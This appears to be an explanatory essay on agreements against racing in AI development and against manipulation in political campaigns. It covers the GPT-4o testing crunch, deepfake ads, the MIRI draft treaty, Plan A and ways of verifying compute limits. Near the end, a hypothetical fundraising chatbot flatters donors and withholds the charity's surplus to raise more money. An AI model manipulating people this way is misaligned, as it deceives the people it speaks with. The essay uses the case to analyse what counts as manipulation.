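# Agreements not to race and not to manipulate: defining, enforcing and sustaining them

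## What racing and manipulation mean here, and what an agreement has to do

In an agreement not to race, rivals promise not to rush a dangerous technology to be first. In an agreement not to manipulate, they promise not to win people over by trickery. The rivals may be companies, national governments, political parties and their candidates, or advertisers. Under either agreement, every rival can gain if all keep the promise, but each has some reason to break it.

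A race is a contest in which each party speeds up, and accepts more risk, because it fears another will get there first. A company that speeds up only because its customers are waiting is not racing. Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, and manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or subverting the target's judgement. Philosophers and lawyers dispute where the boundary lies, but some cases are clear. A candidate who quotes an opponent's voting record is persuading voters without manipulating them, while one who circulates a realistic video of the opponent saying things he never said is, on most accounts, manipulating them.

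Compute means the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of operations (FLOP). A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Google, that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time.

### Two developers and a testing period

Suppose two frontier developers are each close to releasing a new model. Each would like three months to check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, and each would take the three months if it had no competitor. But the first to release will attract customers and engineers. If one developer suspects that the other will test for only a month, it expects to fall behind by testing for three, so it cuts its own testing to a month. The other reasons the same way. Both release models that nobody has tested properly, in roughly the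 same order as if they had each tested for three months.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, called this a race to the bottom on safety. A company that cuts back on safety can expect to finish higher in the race and its rivals lower, which gives them a reason to cut back too. The argument holds only if being first is an advantage, and the three granted that it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also asked why drug companies, which care a great deal about reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom in the same way. They answered that regulators, courts and buyers already make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it.

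Something close to the imagined case happened in May 2024. OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-4o model live, and Fortune (2024) reported that it had timed the event to upstage Google, which was due to show new Gemini features later that week. The Sun Journal reported that testers had squeezed the safety evaluations into a single week over employees' complaints, although this was the first big occasion to apply the company's own new testing rules. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its safety team but insisted that it had not cut corners, according to Windows Central. A year later the pattern seemed to continue. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 but only days to evaluate the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which drew on a Financial Times report. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep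 up with Meta, Google and xAI.

This is decent evidence that a rival's schedule can put pressure on a developer's testing. It is weaker evidence for the full two-sided trap, because nothing in these reports shows Google shortening its own tests in response, and the people who wanted more time were staff, who may not have spoken for management. The claim that developers would prefer to go slower is usually an assumption. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, says only that most practitioners "might prefer" a low-risk approach. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for the part about fear, linking players' unsafe choices to it.

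### Two campaigns and a fabricated video

Suppose two candidates would both rather argue about taxes. Each knows that a fabricated clip might shift a few thousand votes, and each suspects that the other's staff already has one. So each campaign makes its own, and the election is no longer about taxes.

The Republican primary for a US Senate seat in Texas came close to this in early 2026. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in mid-January Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, shared a partly AI-made video of his opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Cornyn's campaign responded with an AI-made ad of Paxton driving a convertible beside women labelled "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Texas law gave neither man much reason to hold back, because a bill requiring campaigns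 to disclose such material had passed the state House the year before but stalled in the state Senate. Whether these ads count as manipulation is arguable. Paxton's looked like a cartoon and carried a small notice calling part of it satire, though fact-checkers told the Tribune that plenty of people take parody literally. There is also no sign that either man would have preferred a cleaner fight, but the exchange does show one campaign responding to the other in kind.

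In Georgia, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman, published a deepfake (a realistic fabricated video) in which Senator Jon Ossoff appeared to say that he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Asked by a newspaper, Ossoff's campaign committed not to use deepfakes that fabricate an opponent's words or actions to mislead voters. Collins's campaign made no such commitment and said it would keep using AI tools, according to CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff*.

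A campaign can use AI or attack an opponent without manipulating voters. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad in which an AI-generated Tooth Fairy can no longer afford to pay children in New York, which presumably deceives nobody. In the model in *A rational choice model of informative positive and negative campaigning* (Polborn and Yi, 2004), candidates who expose each other's weaknesses leave voters better informed on average.

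### The prisoner's dilemma, and where the cases depart from it

Writers on both subjects reach for the same piece of game theory. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does. So both testify, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In general, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by breaching whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual breach. (A breach is any act that breaks the terms of an agreement, open or secret.)

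In a true prisoner's dilemma, a developer would cut its testing even if it knew that its rival would take the full three months, because cutting would then put it ahead. Askell and colleagues used a looser condition, in which each company gains by cutting given what it expects the others to do. An agreement therefore has to reassure parties that would breach only out of fear that others will, but it needs a penalty to deter those that would breach even if they trusted their rivals.

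People disagree about which of these describes the contest over AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that states should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first present that view as a prisoner's dilemma, then argue that racing alone brings less benefit than it seems to, because a hasty winner might lose control of its own system and a loser could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. In their revised ranking, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, and racing is the better choice only if the opponent races too. These are judgements about a technology nobody has built, and they call their doubts about the benefits inconclusive. If they are roughly right, though, the problem is more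 that states distrust each other than that they are tempted to race alone.

The campaign case is open to a similar doubt. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, attributed 81 percent of the AI-made ads it found before the November 2026 midterm elections to Republicans and 12 percent to Democrats, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns*. If both parties were trapped in the same dilemma, we would expect their shares to be closer. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Democrats were betting that voters would see the ads as a sign of dishonesty and punish Republicans for them. If they are right, restraint is the better tactic and needs no agreement to support it.

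The suspects' story also fits the two cases badly because a cheated party may not be able to respond in time. When the same parties play the game repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation in the next round may keep everyone honest. But a race can end with one winner, and people worry that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else and make retaliation impossible. A breakout is a secret advance meant to gain such a lead before others can respond, and the response window is the time in which a party can still answer a breakout before losing its position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who see the race this way could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if the alternative is to lag behind a rival. Askell and colleagues were less sure that the race has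 an end. AI development may be a permanent contest to stay ahead, in which case the others can recover the ground they lose to a breach. Elections also have a single winner, but the date is known and the parties usually meet again. Even so, a fabricated clip that appears the night before the vote leaves almost no response window.

Racing and manipulation can also harm people who are not parties to the agreement. The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma harm only each other, but a campaign's manipulation works on voters, and untested AI can injure people who never bought it. Some of the damage from manipulation outlasts the election. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that AI is worsening Americans' loss of faith in institutions to tell them what is true. A voter who ends up believing nothing is still worse off,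 even if the two campaigns' fabrications cancel each other out.

Outsiders can also lose from an agreement. Companies can be trapped in a price war that benefits their customers, which is why antitrust law forbids them to agree to end it. Two candidates who promised never to criticise each other would benefit at the voters' expense. Askell and colleagues therefore insisted that developers can agree on a minimum standard of safety while competing over everything else.

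### Who can punish a breach

Promises of this sort take several legal and informal shapes, and the practical difference between them lies in who can make a breach costly.

| Form | What it is | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | An expectation that people share, often unwritten | Anyone who disapproves, through criticism, lost votes or lost business |
| Voluntary pledge | A public promise | The same people, who can now quote the promise |
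| Contract | An exchange of promises that a court will enforce | The other party to it, by suing |
| Statute | A law, which binds people whether or not they agreed | The state, through regulators, prosecutors and courts |
| Treaty | A binding agreement between states | Chiefly the other states, through sanctions or by withdrawing |

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, distinguished punishment by peers from punishment by institutions. Peers who punish a violator bear the burden themselves. In an AI race, they might refuse to share knowledge with the violator, or spread word of its conduct so that it struggles to recruit. An institution such as a court costs money to set up but can restrict people's options more effectively. Treaties resemble institutions but mostly depend on peers for enforcement. Han and colleagues noted that experience with agreements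 on climate, fisheries and timber suggests that the parties' sovereignty makes compliance difficult, and perhaps impossible, to enforce.

Campaigning offers examples from the weak end of the table to the middle. A November 2025 study found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and public to object, but by mid-2026 PolitiFact saw signs of that norm weakening. Ossoff's commitment was a pledge. By Solender's count, statutes in four US states prohibit some political deepfakes, and statutes in 27 more require some form of disclosure. No federal law deals specifically with AI-made political ads. Several AI developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House on independent safety testing before GPT-4o appeared. As the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* pointed out, the companies themselves were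 responsible for ensuring that they complied.

It also matters who signs an agreement. The ads that later showed Ossoff in a beauty salon came from the Senate Leadership Fund, an outside spending group, so a pact between the two candidates would not have covered them. If two developers agree to test for three months, a third can still release after one. A treaty binds governments, which must then pass their own laws to bind the companies.

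### Three tasks

Whatever form an agreement takes, the people who make it have to define the forbidden act, detect and punish breaches, and keep the agreement worthwhile as conditions change.

Racing and manipulation are hard to define because the plain-language offence is often a state of mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about advanced AI are driven primarily by the aim of getting there before others. That definition works in an argument, but inspectors cannot observe motives. Negotiators have to substitute something visible, such as a minimum testing period or a ceiling on training compute, and a developer can satisfy a three-month minimum with three months of perfunctory tests. The wording of Ossoff's commitment is also hard to apply. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate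 in Texas, reciting social media posts that he had written years earlier, though he never recorded the video. A pledge can fail over whether such a video fabricates his words, his actions or neither.

Detection depends on monitoring, which means gathering information that shows whether parties are complying. Outsiders learned about GPT-4o's single week of testing because employees talked to reporters, and when OpenAI denied cutting corners, they had no independent way to check. The Wesleyan researchers follow news stories, search for disclaimers and watch for telltale visuals, as described in Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They call the result an undercount, and only 27 percent of the ads they had found by October carried an AI label. Monitoring can also produce a false alarm, a finding of breach against a party that complied, which may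 set off retaliation that ends an agreement everyone was keeping. Han and colleagues reported from models and laboratory work that the penalty should grow with the severity of the offence and hurt the offender much more than it hurts the punisher.

Even a well-drafted, well-policed agreement can stop being worth keeping. Askell and colleagues listed what favours cooperation: trust between the parties, large shared gains from restraint, little to lose if a partner cheats, little to gain from cheating, and heavy shared losses if everyone cheats. Any of these can change after the signing. The Wesleyan researchers found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 election cycle and more than $137 million by October 2026, so keeping a pact would have required almost no sacrifice from campaigns in 2024 but a real one two years later. The sturdiest arrangement is a self-enforcing agreement,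 which each party prefers to keep, even without an outside enforcer, given how the others will respond to a breach. A more modest option is a conditional commitment, which binds a party only if a stated condition holds, such as rivals making the same promise. It would have spared Ossoff from being bound alone, but it never takes effect if every party waits for the others to go first.

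## Technical and policy proposals: defining a limit on AI development and checking it

Since inspectors cannot observe motives, people who draft AI agreements look for a limit that inspectors can check by counting chips, reading logs or testing models. Governments may be much more willing to accept rules they can reliably verify, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

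### Five things an agreement could limit

The most developed proposal is a cap on the compute used to train any single model. Compute is suited to inspection because it can be counted and because only a few companies have enough of it to matter, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But a cap limits capability only indirectly, since developers can get better results from the same training compute by using better data or by letting a finished model work longer on each answer.

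Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty against building AI that far outstrips people at every mental task, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could, after two years, train a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. To keep capability from rising, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and it would reach 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform that much computation in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the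 compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

An if-then commitment limits AI development according to what a model can do. If a model reaches a capability checkpoint, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, its developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Cheaper training does not loosen this limit, but developers reach the checkpoint sooner and have less time to build the safeguards. Evaluators can miss an ability they did not think to test for, and a model that seemed harmless may seem dangerous once someone finds a better way to prompt it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability than compute, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it. A model that fails a test already exists and can be stolen.

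A limit on the rate of progress would let development continue but spread it over more years. Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters behind a proposal called Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year. But there is no agreed unit of progress. If the parties use test scores, a developer might reach the year's allowance by June and then have to withhold improvements it has already made, giving it a secret lead that it would be tempted to use. If they limit hardware instead, for example by capping the number of AI chips that factories make each year, they can count the chips but would miss gains from better methods. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the same chips would do three times as much work a year later.

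Other proposals focus on the use of AI to build its successors, since that could speed up everything else. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests pacing this automation by moving resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. It treats the balance of benefits and drawbacks as uncertain, so it recommends government intervention only against activities that could do serious and irreversible harm. An inspector might check which model is running on a company's internal chips and how many chips it occupies. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes checking a company's claim that the model doing its internal research is a specific one that has passed agreed tests. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in the demand for them. Such a check misses engineers who use a model elsewhere. It also leaves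 open how much AI help counts as automation, since a programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug is already using AI to build AI. As models become more efficient, a fixed limit on chips would allow more automated research.

Developers could also promise a minimum share of their compute to safety research. Inspectors would add up the chip-hours spent on safety projects and divide by the total. They would struggle to decide which projects count, since research that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product. Chip-hours also don't measure the quality of the research. And as algorithms improve, a developer can get more out of the rest of its compute, so it could keep a 20 percent promise while its models advanced as fast as ever. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on Plan A, described a different split in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), with 80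 percent of compute for serving customers and 20 percent for research and development. Inspectors would then not have to separate safe research from dangerous research, though they would still have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

The compute cap is the easiest of these limits to check from outside a company, but it is also among the quickest to lose effectiveness. Scher and colleagues accept the cap and try to keep it effective.

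### The MIRI draft, article by article

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement of fifteen articles that would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), possibly for decades. MIRI is a non-profit whose leaders believe that ASI would kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in the draft as guesses for negotiators to revise.

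Under Article I, each state promises not to build ASI, to stop anyone on its territory from building it and not to impede reasonable measures against outsiders who try. Article II defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can test for that ability, so anyone who exceeds the agreement's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build ASI, whatever their real purpose.

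Article III sets up a technical body to run the system and an Executive Council to oversee it. The United States and China are the council's first members, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the technical body's director can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Article IV sets the thresholds. States ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models, but nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train one further. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

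Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low, at 10²⁴ FLOP. They wanted a margin because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model and because they expected algorithms to improve. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The ceiling was based on the algorithms of August 2025. If algorithms have kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2026 achieves roughly what 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP did then, so the gap between the ceiling and DeepSeek-R1 has nearly disappeared.

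Article V requires states to find every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s within 120 days and move it into a facility they have declared for inspection. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models. The threshold is a compromise. Very few individuals own sixteen H100s, and a cluster of that size would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling, but the drafters admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find.

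Under Article VI, inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Members can normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. They need the whole council's consent to sell chip-making machinery, even to one another, because a state could join, build up an industry and then leave. The council may also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. Article VII requires continuous checks on what the declared chips are doing. If inspectors cannot tell, the owner must switch the chips off.

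Articles VIII and IX cover research, because a compute cap alone would soon be useless. States would ban work on much more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope to keep the ban narrow. But a training technique found while building a medical model may work just as well in a general-purpose one, so officials would have to rule on many close cases. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

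Article X lets states request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the suspect site within 24 hours of the council's call. But an inspection needs the council's consensus, and nothing in the text excludes the accused from the vote, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own site. Under Article XI, which covers disputes, either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The agreement partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and see everything the technical body collects. Still, if one of the two cheats, the other will have to rely mostly on its own remedies, which Article XII allows to go as far as military strikes.

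The last three articles are about keeping the agreement current and keeping states in it. Under Article XIII, the technical body tests newly trained models to see whether the thresholds should change. Article XIV allows amendments by consensus of the council and requires a review conference every three years. Under Article XV, a state may leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties. This requirement also seems optimistic, because a government that leaves in order to build ASI will want to keep its chips.

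### Plan A: a slowdown in place of a halt

In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and their fellow forecasters published a milder alternative, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which they call a recommendation, not a prediction. It is a detailed scenario of what the American and Chinese governments could do. The two governments agree to a "verified slowdown", a phrase Axios quotes from the plan, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 when companies would otherwise have built it by 2030. In the meantime, companies in several countries keep building larger systems, slowly and under supervision.

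The two plans differ most over research. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to publish a much better training method. Plan A would require companies to make their research public. A critic of the plan explains at Algorism that this is meant to stop any company from hiding a dangerous breakthrough and any government from secretly training a model to be loyal to it.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that free publication will probably give somebody an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, after which limits on data centres would not help. Defenders replied that Plan A includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would leave the public less able to judge the risks. Another participant warned that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could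 run it without the other finding out.

The disagreement depends partly on whether researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms. One participant guessed that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, limits on compute would also slow research, and the MIRI ban would be less necessary. Plan A could fail within a few years if the guess is much too high. One defender of Plan A conceded that a halt of 25 years or more, which the scenario includes as an option called Plan S, might be better.

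The plans also differ in where they put the chips. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the chips would be in data centres that both sides audit. Rival powers would install monitoring devices in each other's facilities, and each side's newest computers would be on territory the other could reach, so a government that broke the deal would lose the machines it needed to benefit from doing so. This brings Plan A closer to a self-enforcing agreement. Scher and colleagues mention similar mechanisms, including switches that would let each country shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the text of their proposed agreement.

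Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any of this would keep the two countries in the deal. The plan requires declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99 percent of the world's AI compute. Even if that worked, it would not give a government a reason to stay after its leaders or its relative strength changed. Friedman also disputes the claim that the system needs no trust, because each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and whoever settles disputes.

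### Checking compliance, step by step

**Declaring and counting chips.** Owners declare their chips, and authorities compare the declarations with the sales records of chip makers and distributors. A shortfall means that some chips are missing. Governments could start this now with ordinary legal powers. New chips are easier to count than existing ones, because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and only a handful of companies make the other key components. Scher and colleagues think, for example, that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range wide enough to leave room for suspicion about undeclared chips.

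They propose to find the largest clusters first:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it | Can satellites help to find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run started on the first day. The schedule does not fit well with Article V, which allows only 120 days to locate everything.

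**Inspecting data centres.** Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip uses about as much as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines, substations and waste heat, and inspectors can then visit to confirm what is inside. Scher and colleagues expect that states could locate the large sites within days or weeks. To find small clusters, investigators would have to rely on sales records, informants and police work.

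Some readers of Plan A called this kind of tracking a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds with an anecdote about a Washington insider who kept proposing regulation he thought was obvious, while technologists told him that enforcing it would take a world dictatorship. The suggestion that such fears are exaggerated is fair for the chip rules, since hardly anyone owns sixteen H100s. It is less reassuring about the MIRI draft's research ban, under which officials would track individual scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but consider the race more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of ASI.

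**Checking training records.** Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. The operator declares each job, including its code and data. Inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether they get the same result. They can also compare the records with the site's power use and network traffic. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could restrict a site to running models by allowing it only slow cables. None of these checks detects jobs run on undeclared chips, so inspectors have to count the chips first.

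Assessments of these methods differ. The United Nations brief says that verifiers can confirm, now or soon, the amount of compute, how it is divided between training and use, and where training data came from. Friedman reports that Plan A's own assessment is more pessimistic, with core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring either not started or behind schedule. Both could be true, since confirming a cooperative company's claims at one site is easier than catching a government that is trying to cheat across hundreds of sites.

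Running a model is harder to police than training one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating ASI, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that this would change as models improved, and their judgement is now more than a year old.

**Hardware-enabled guarantees.** Chips could do some of the monitoring themselves. A chip might report its location, prove what kind of job it is running, or stop working unless several governments renew its licence. Current chips have some of the necessary security features, but probably not enough to stop a determined state from bypassing them.

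Scher and colleagues took their estimates of the time needed from *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024). Workable but less secure versions could be ready in months. Versions that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years to develop, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. Replacing existing chips with secure ones might then take another four years, although Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could modify old chips in one or two if governments already knew where the chips were. Harack judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that verification for data centres as a whole could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Harack was more doubtful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are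 severe.

**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Few people have the skills a secret AI project would need. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and believe that only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview many of them regularly. Under the MIRI draft, states would cancel any contract term that stops employees from reporting a breach, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. None of this requires new technology. These measures would work better against large projects than against a handful of researchers with ordinary computers.

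An **embedded evaluator** is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for an international version called Whole-Lab Inspection. Inspectors from the United States and China would move freely around frontier companies and could read, but not alter, the companies' messages and work logs. If these inspections are enough to check a slowdown, governments lack only the political will and need not wait years for better chips.

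The argument is convincing for known companies. Someone reading a laboratory's messages could learn about a forbidden project long before it showed up in the laboratory's electricity use. But inspectors have to know that a laboratory exists before they can enter it, so they would still need the chip count. Each country would also have to let its main rival read its most valuable commercial secrets, a familiar difficulty in arms control. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, which would be a gentler test of the idea because neither company has agreed to let in a foreign government.

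### Punishing a breach

The mildest serious penalty is to cut off an offender's supply of chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that etch the most advanced processors, so a coalition that included the right countries could stop sales to the offender almost completely. But this penalty works slowly, because the offender keeps the chips it already has until they wear out or become obsolete. Sanctions are slower still. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite them.

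If an offender is close to a breakout, other states may have no time for either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states rely on the threat of sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. The threat does not require a treaty, but rivals need good enough intelligence to notice the project in time.

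Scher and colleagues include a similar threat in their agreement. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is building ASI may use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware. It must try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency. The member must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The council reviews the action but does not have to approve it first.

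### The objection that outsiders will overtake

One objection to pausing AI development is that careless countries may overtake the careful ones that stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement. In a separate reply to the objection, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and that companies there could undercut those in member countries by avoiding compliance costs.

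The team replies that outsiders would not have the chips. The United States, China and their close allies control almost the whole supply chain, and outsiders could not rent members' chips for forbidden work because inspectors would monitor their use. Members would offer joining states access to shared computing and help with the costs of monitoring. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and, if they tried to build ASI, sabotage.

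This is a good answer for a country with few chips of its own, but it depends on China joining, since China has a large stock of chips and a growing chip industry. It is also weaker against research than against hardware. The team concedes that outsiders' better algorithms could in principle cancel the coalition's advantage, but expects this to take a country short of compute many years. That seems plausible if researchers need large experiments to make progress, which is also the point in dispute between Plan A and its critics.

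The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, worries more about China as a member. It argues that China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, so a deal on AI would mostly restrain the United States. Scher and colleagues can reply that they designed their draft for parties that distrust each other, and that trade deals seldom provide for foreign inspectors in factories. But the council's voting rule would protect China from formal censure if it cheated, so the United States would have to trust its own intelligence and be willing to act on it.

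### The objection that deterrence may misfire

A threat of sabotage deters only if everyone knows what will trigger it. From the outside, a data centre training an ordinary commercial model may look much like one being used to pursue superintelligence, so a rival could attack by mistake. The threat may also encourage a government to hide its project or rush to finish it before anyone can respond, and an attack could start a war.

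Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answered that states can make deterrence more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people. Scher and colleagues reply that spelling out the conditions in a treaty makes misjudgement less likely than leaving them unstated. Inspections would help too, because a state that can visit a site has less need to guess. Scher and colleagues also set their compute ceiling below the level they believed dangerous, so a state that crossed it would not immediately have superintelligence, and the others would have longer to respond than the three-hour figure for the largest clusters suggests.

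These replies work better for small countries than for the United States and China, the two that matter most. Members promise under Article XII not to retaliate against a justified attack, but outsiders make no such promise, and a member under attack may not agree that the attack was justified. The drafters' precedents for military action are the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025, and neither country had nuclear weapons. Because the United States and China both have them, either might reasonably doubt that the other would bomb its data centres over a training run, and so have less reason to forgo one.

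## Conceptual and legal analysis: what counts as manipulation

Inspectors cannot count acts of manipulation the way they can count chips. If two campaigns or two AI companies promise not to manipulate people, they need wording that lets both judge afterwards whether a particular message broke the promise. Philosophers have offered several definitions, computer scientists have adapted them to AI, and the European Union has written one into law. These definitions classify even some fairly ordinary cases differently.

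Imagine a charity that buys mosquito nets and raises money through a chatbot on its website. The chatbot starts every conversation by saying that it is an AI system and that its job is to raise money. Everything it says is true, but the charity trained it to bring in as much money as possible, and it chooses what to say to suit each visitor. It tells a retired nurse about a child with malaria and praises her thirty years of service. It gives an accountant the cost per net and compliments him on his sharp questions. It tells neither of them that the charity already has enough money for two years, because visitors who hear that tend to give less.

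### Four philosophical accounts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving wants to change Tonya's mind. He might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, or threaten to sulk. People would ordinarily call any of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Whether manipulation is wrong is a separate question, since Irving may be right to manipulate Tonya if he is an interrogator and she has hidden a bomb.

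An influential answer is that manipulation is hidden influence. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as influencing someone without their conscious awareness, or in ways that keep them from becoming aware by undermining assumptions they can usually rely on. On this account, friends who parade martinis in front of you when you ought not to drink are not manipulating you, because they are tempting you openly. But friends are manipulating you if they know you worry about your weight and post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, even if the articles are true and you agree that you should drink less.

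Open guilt-tripping is the standard counterexample to defining manipulation as hidden influence. A father who tells his daughter that she would visit more often if she loved him hides nothing, yet many people would call him manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that if she cannot resist, he has coerced her, and if she can resist but gives in, she has merely acted on a bad reason. This reply preserves their definition, but it stretches "coercion" to cover a very effective guilt trip. A pact based on their definition would allow campaigns to shame voters openly, which the parties might or might not want.

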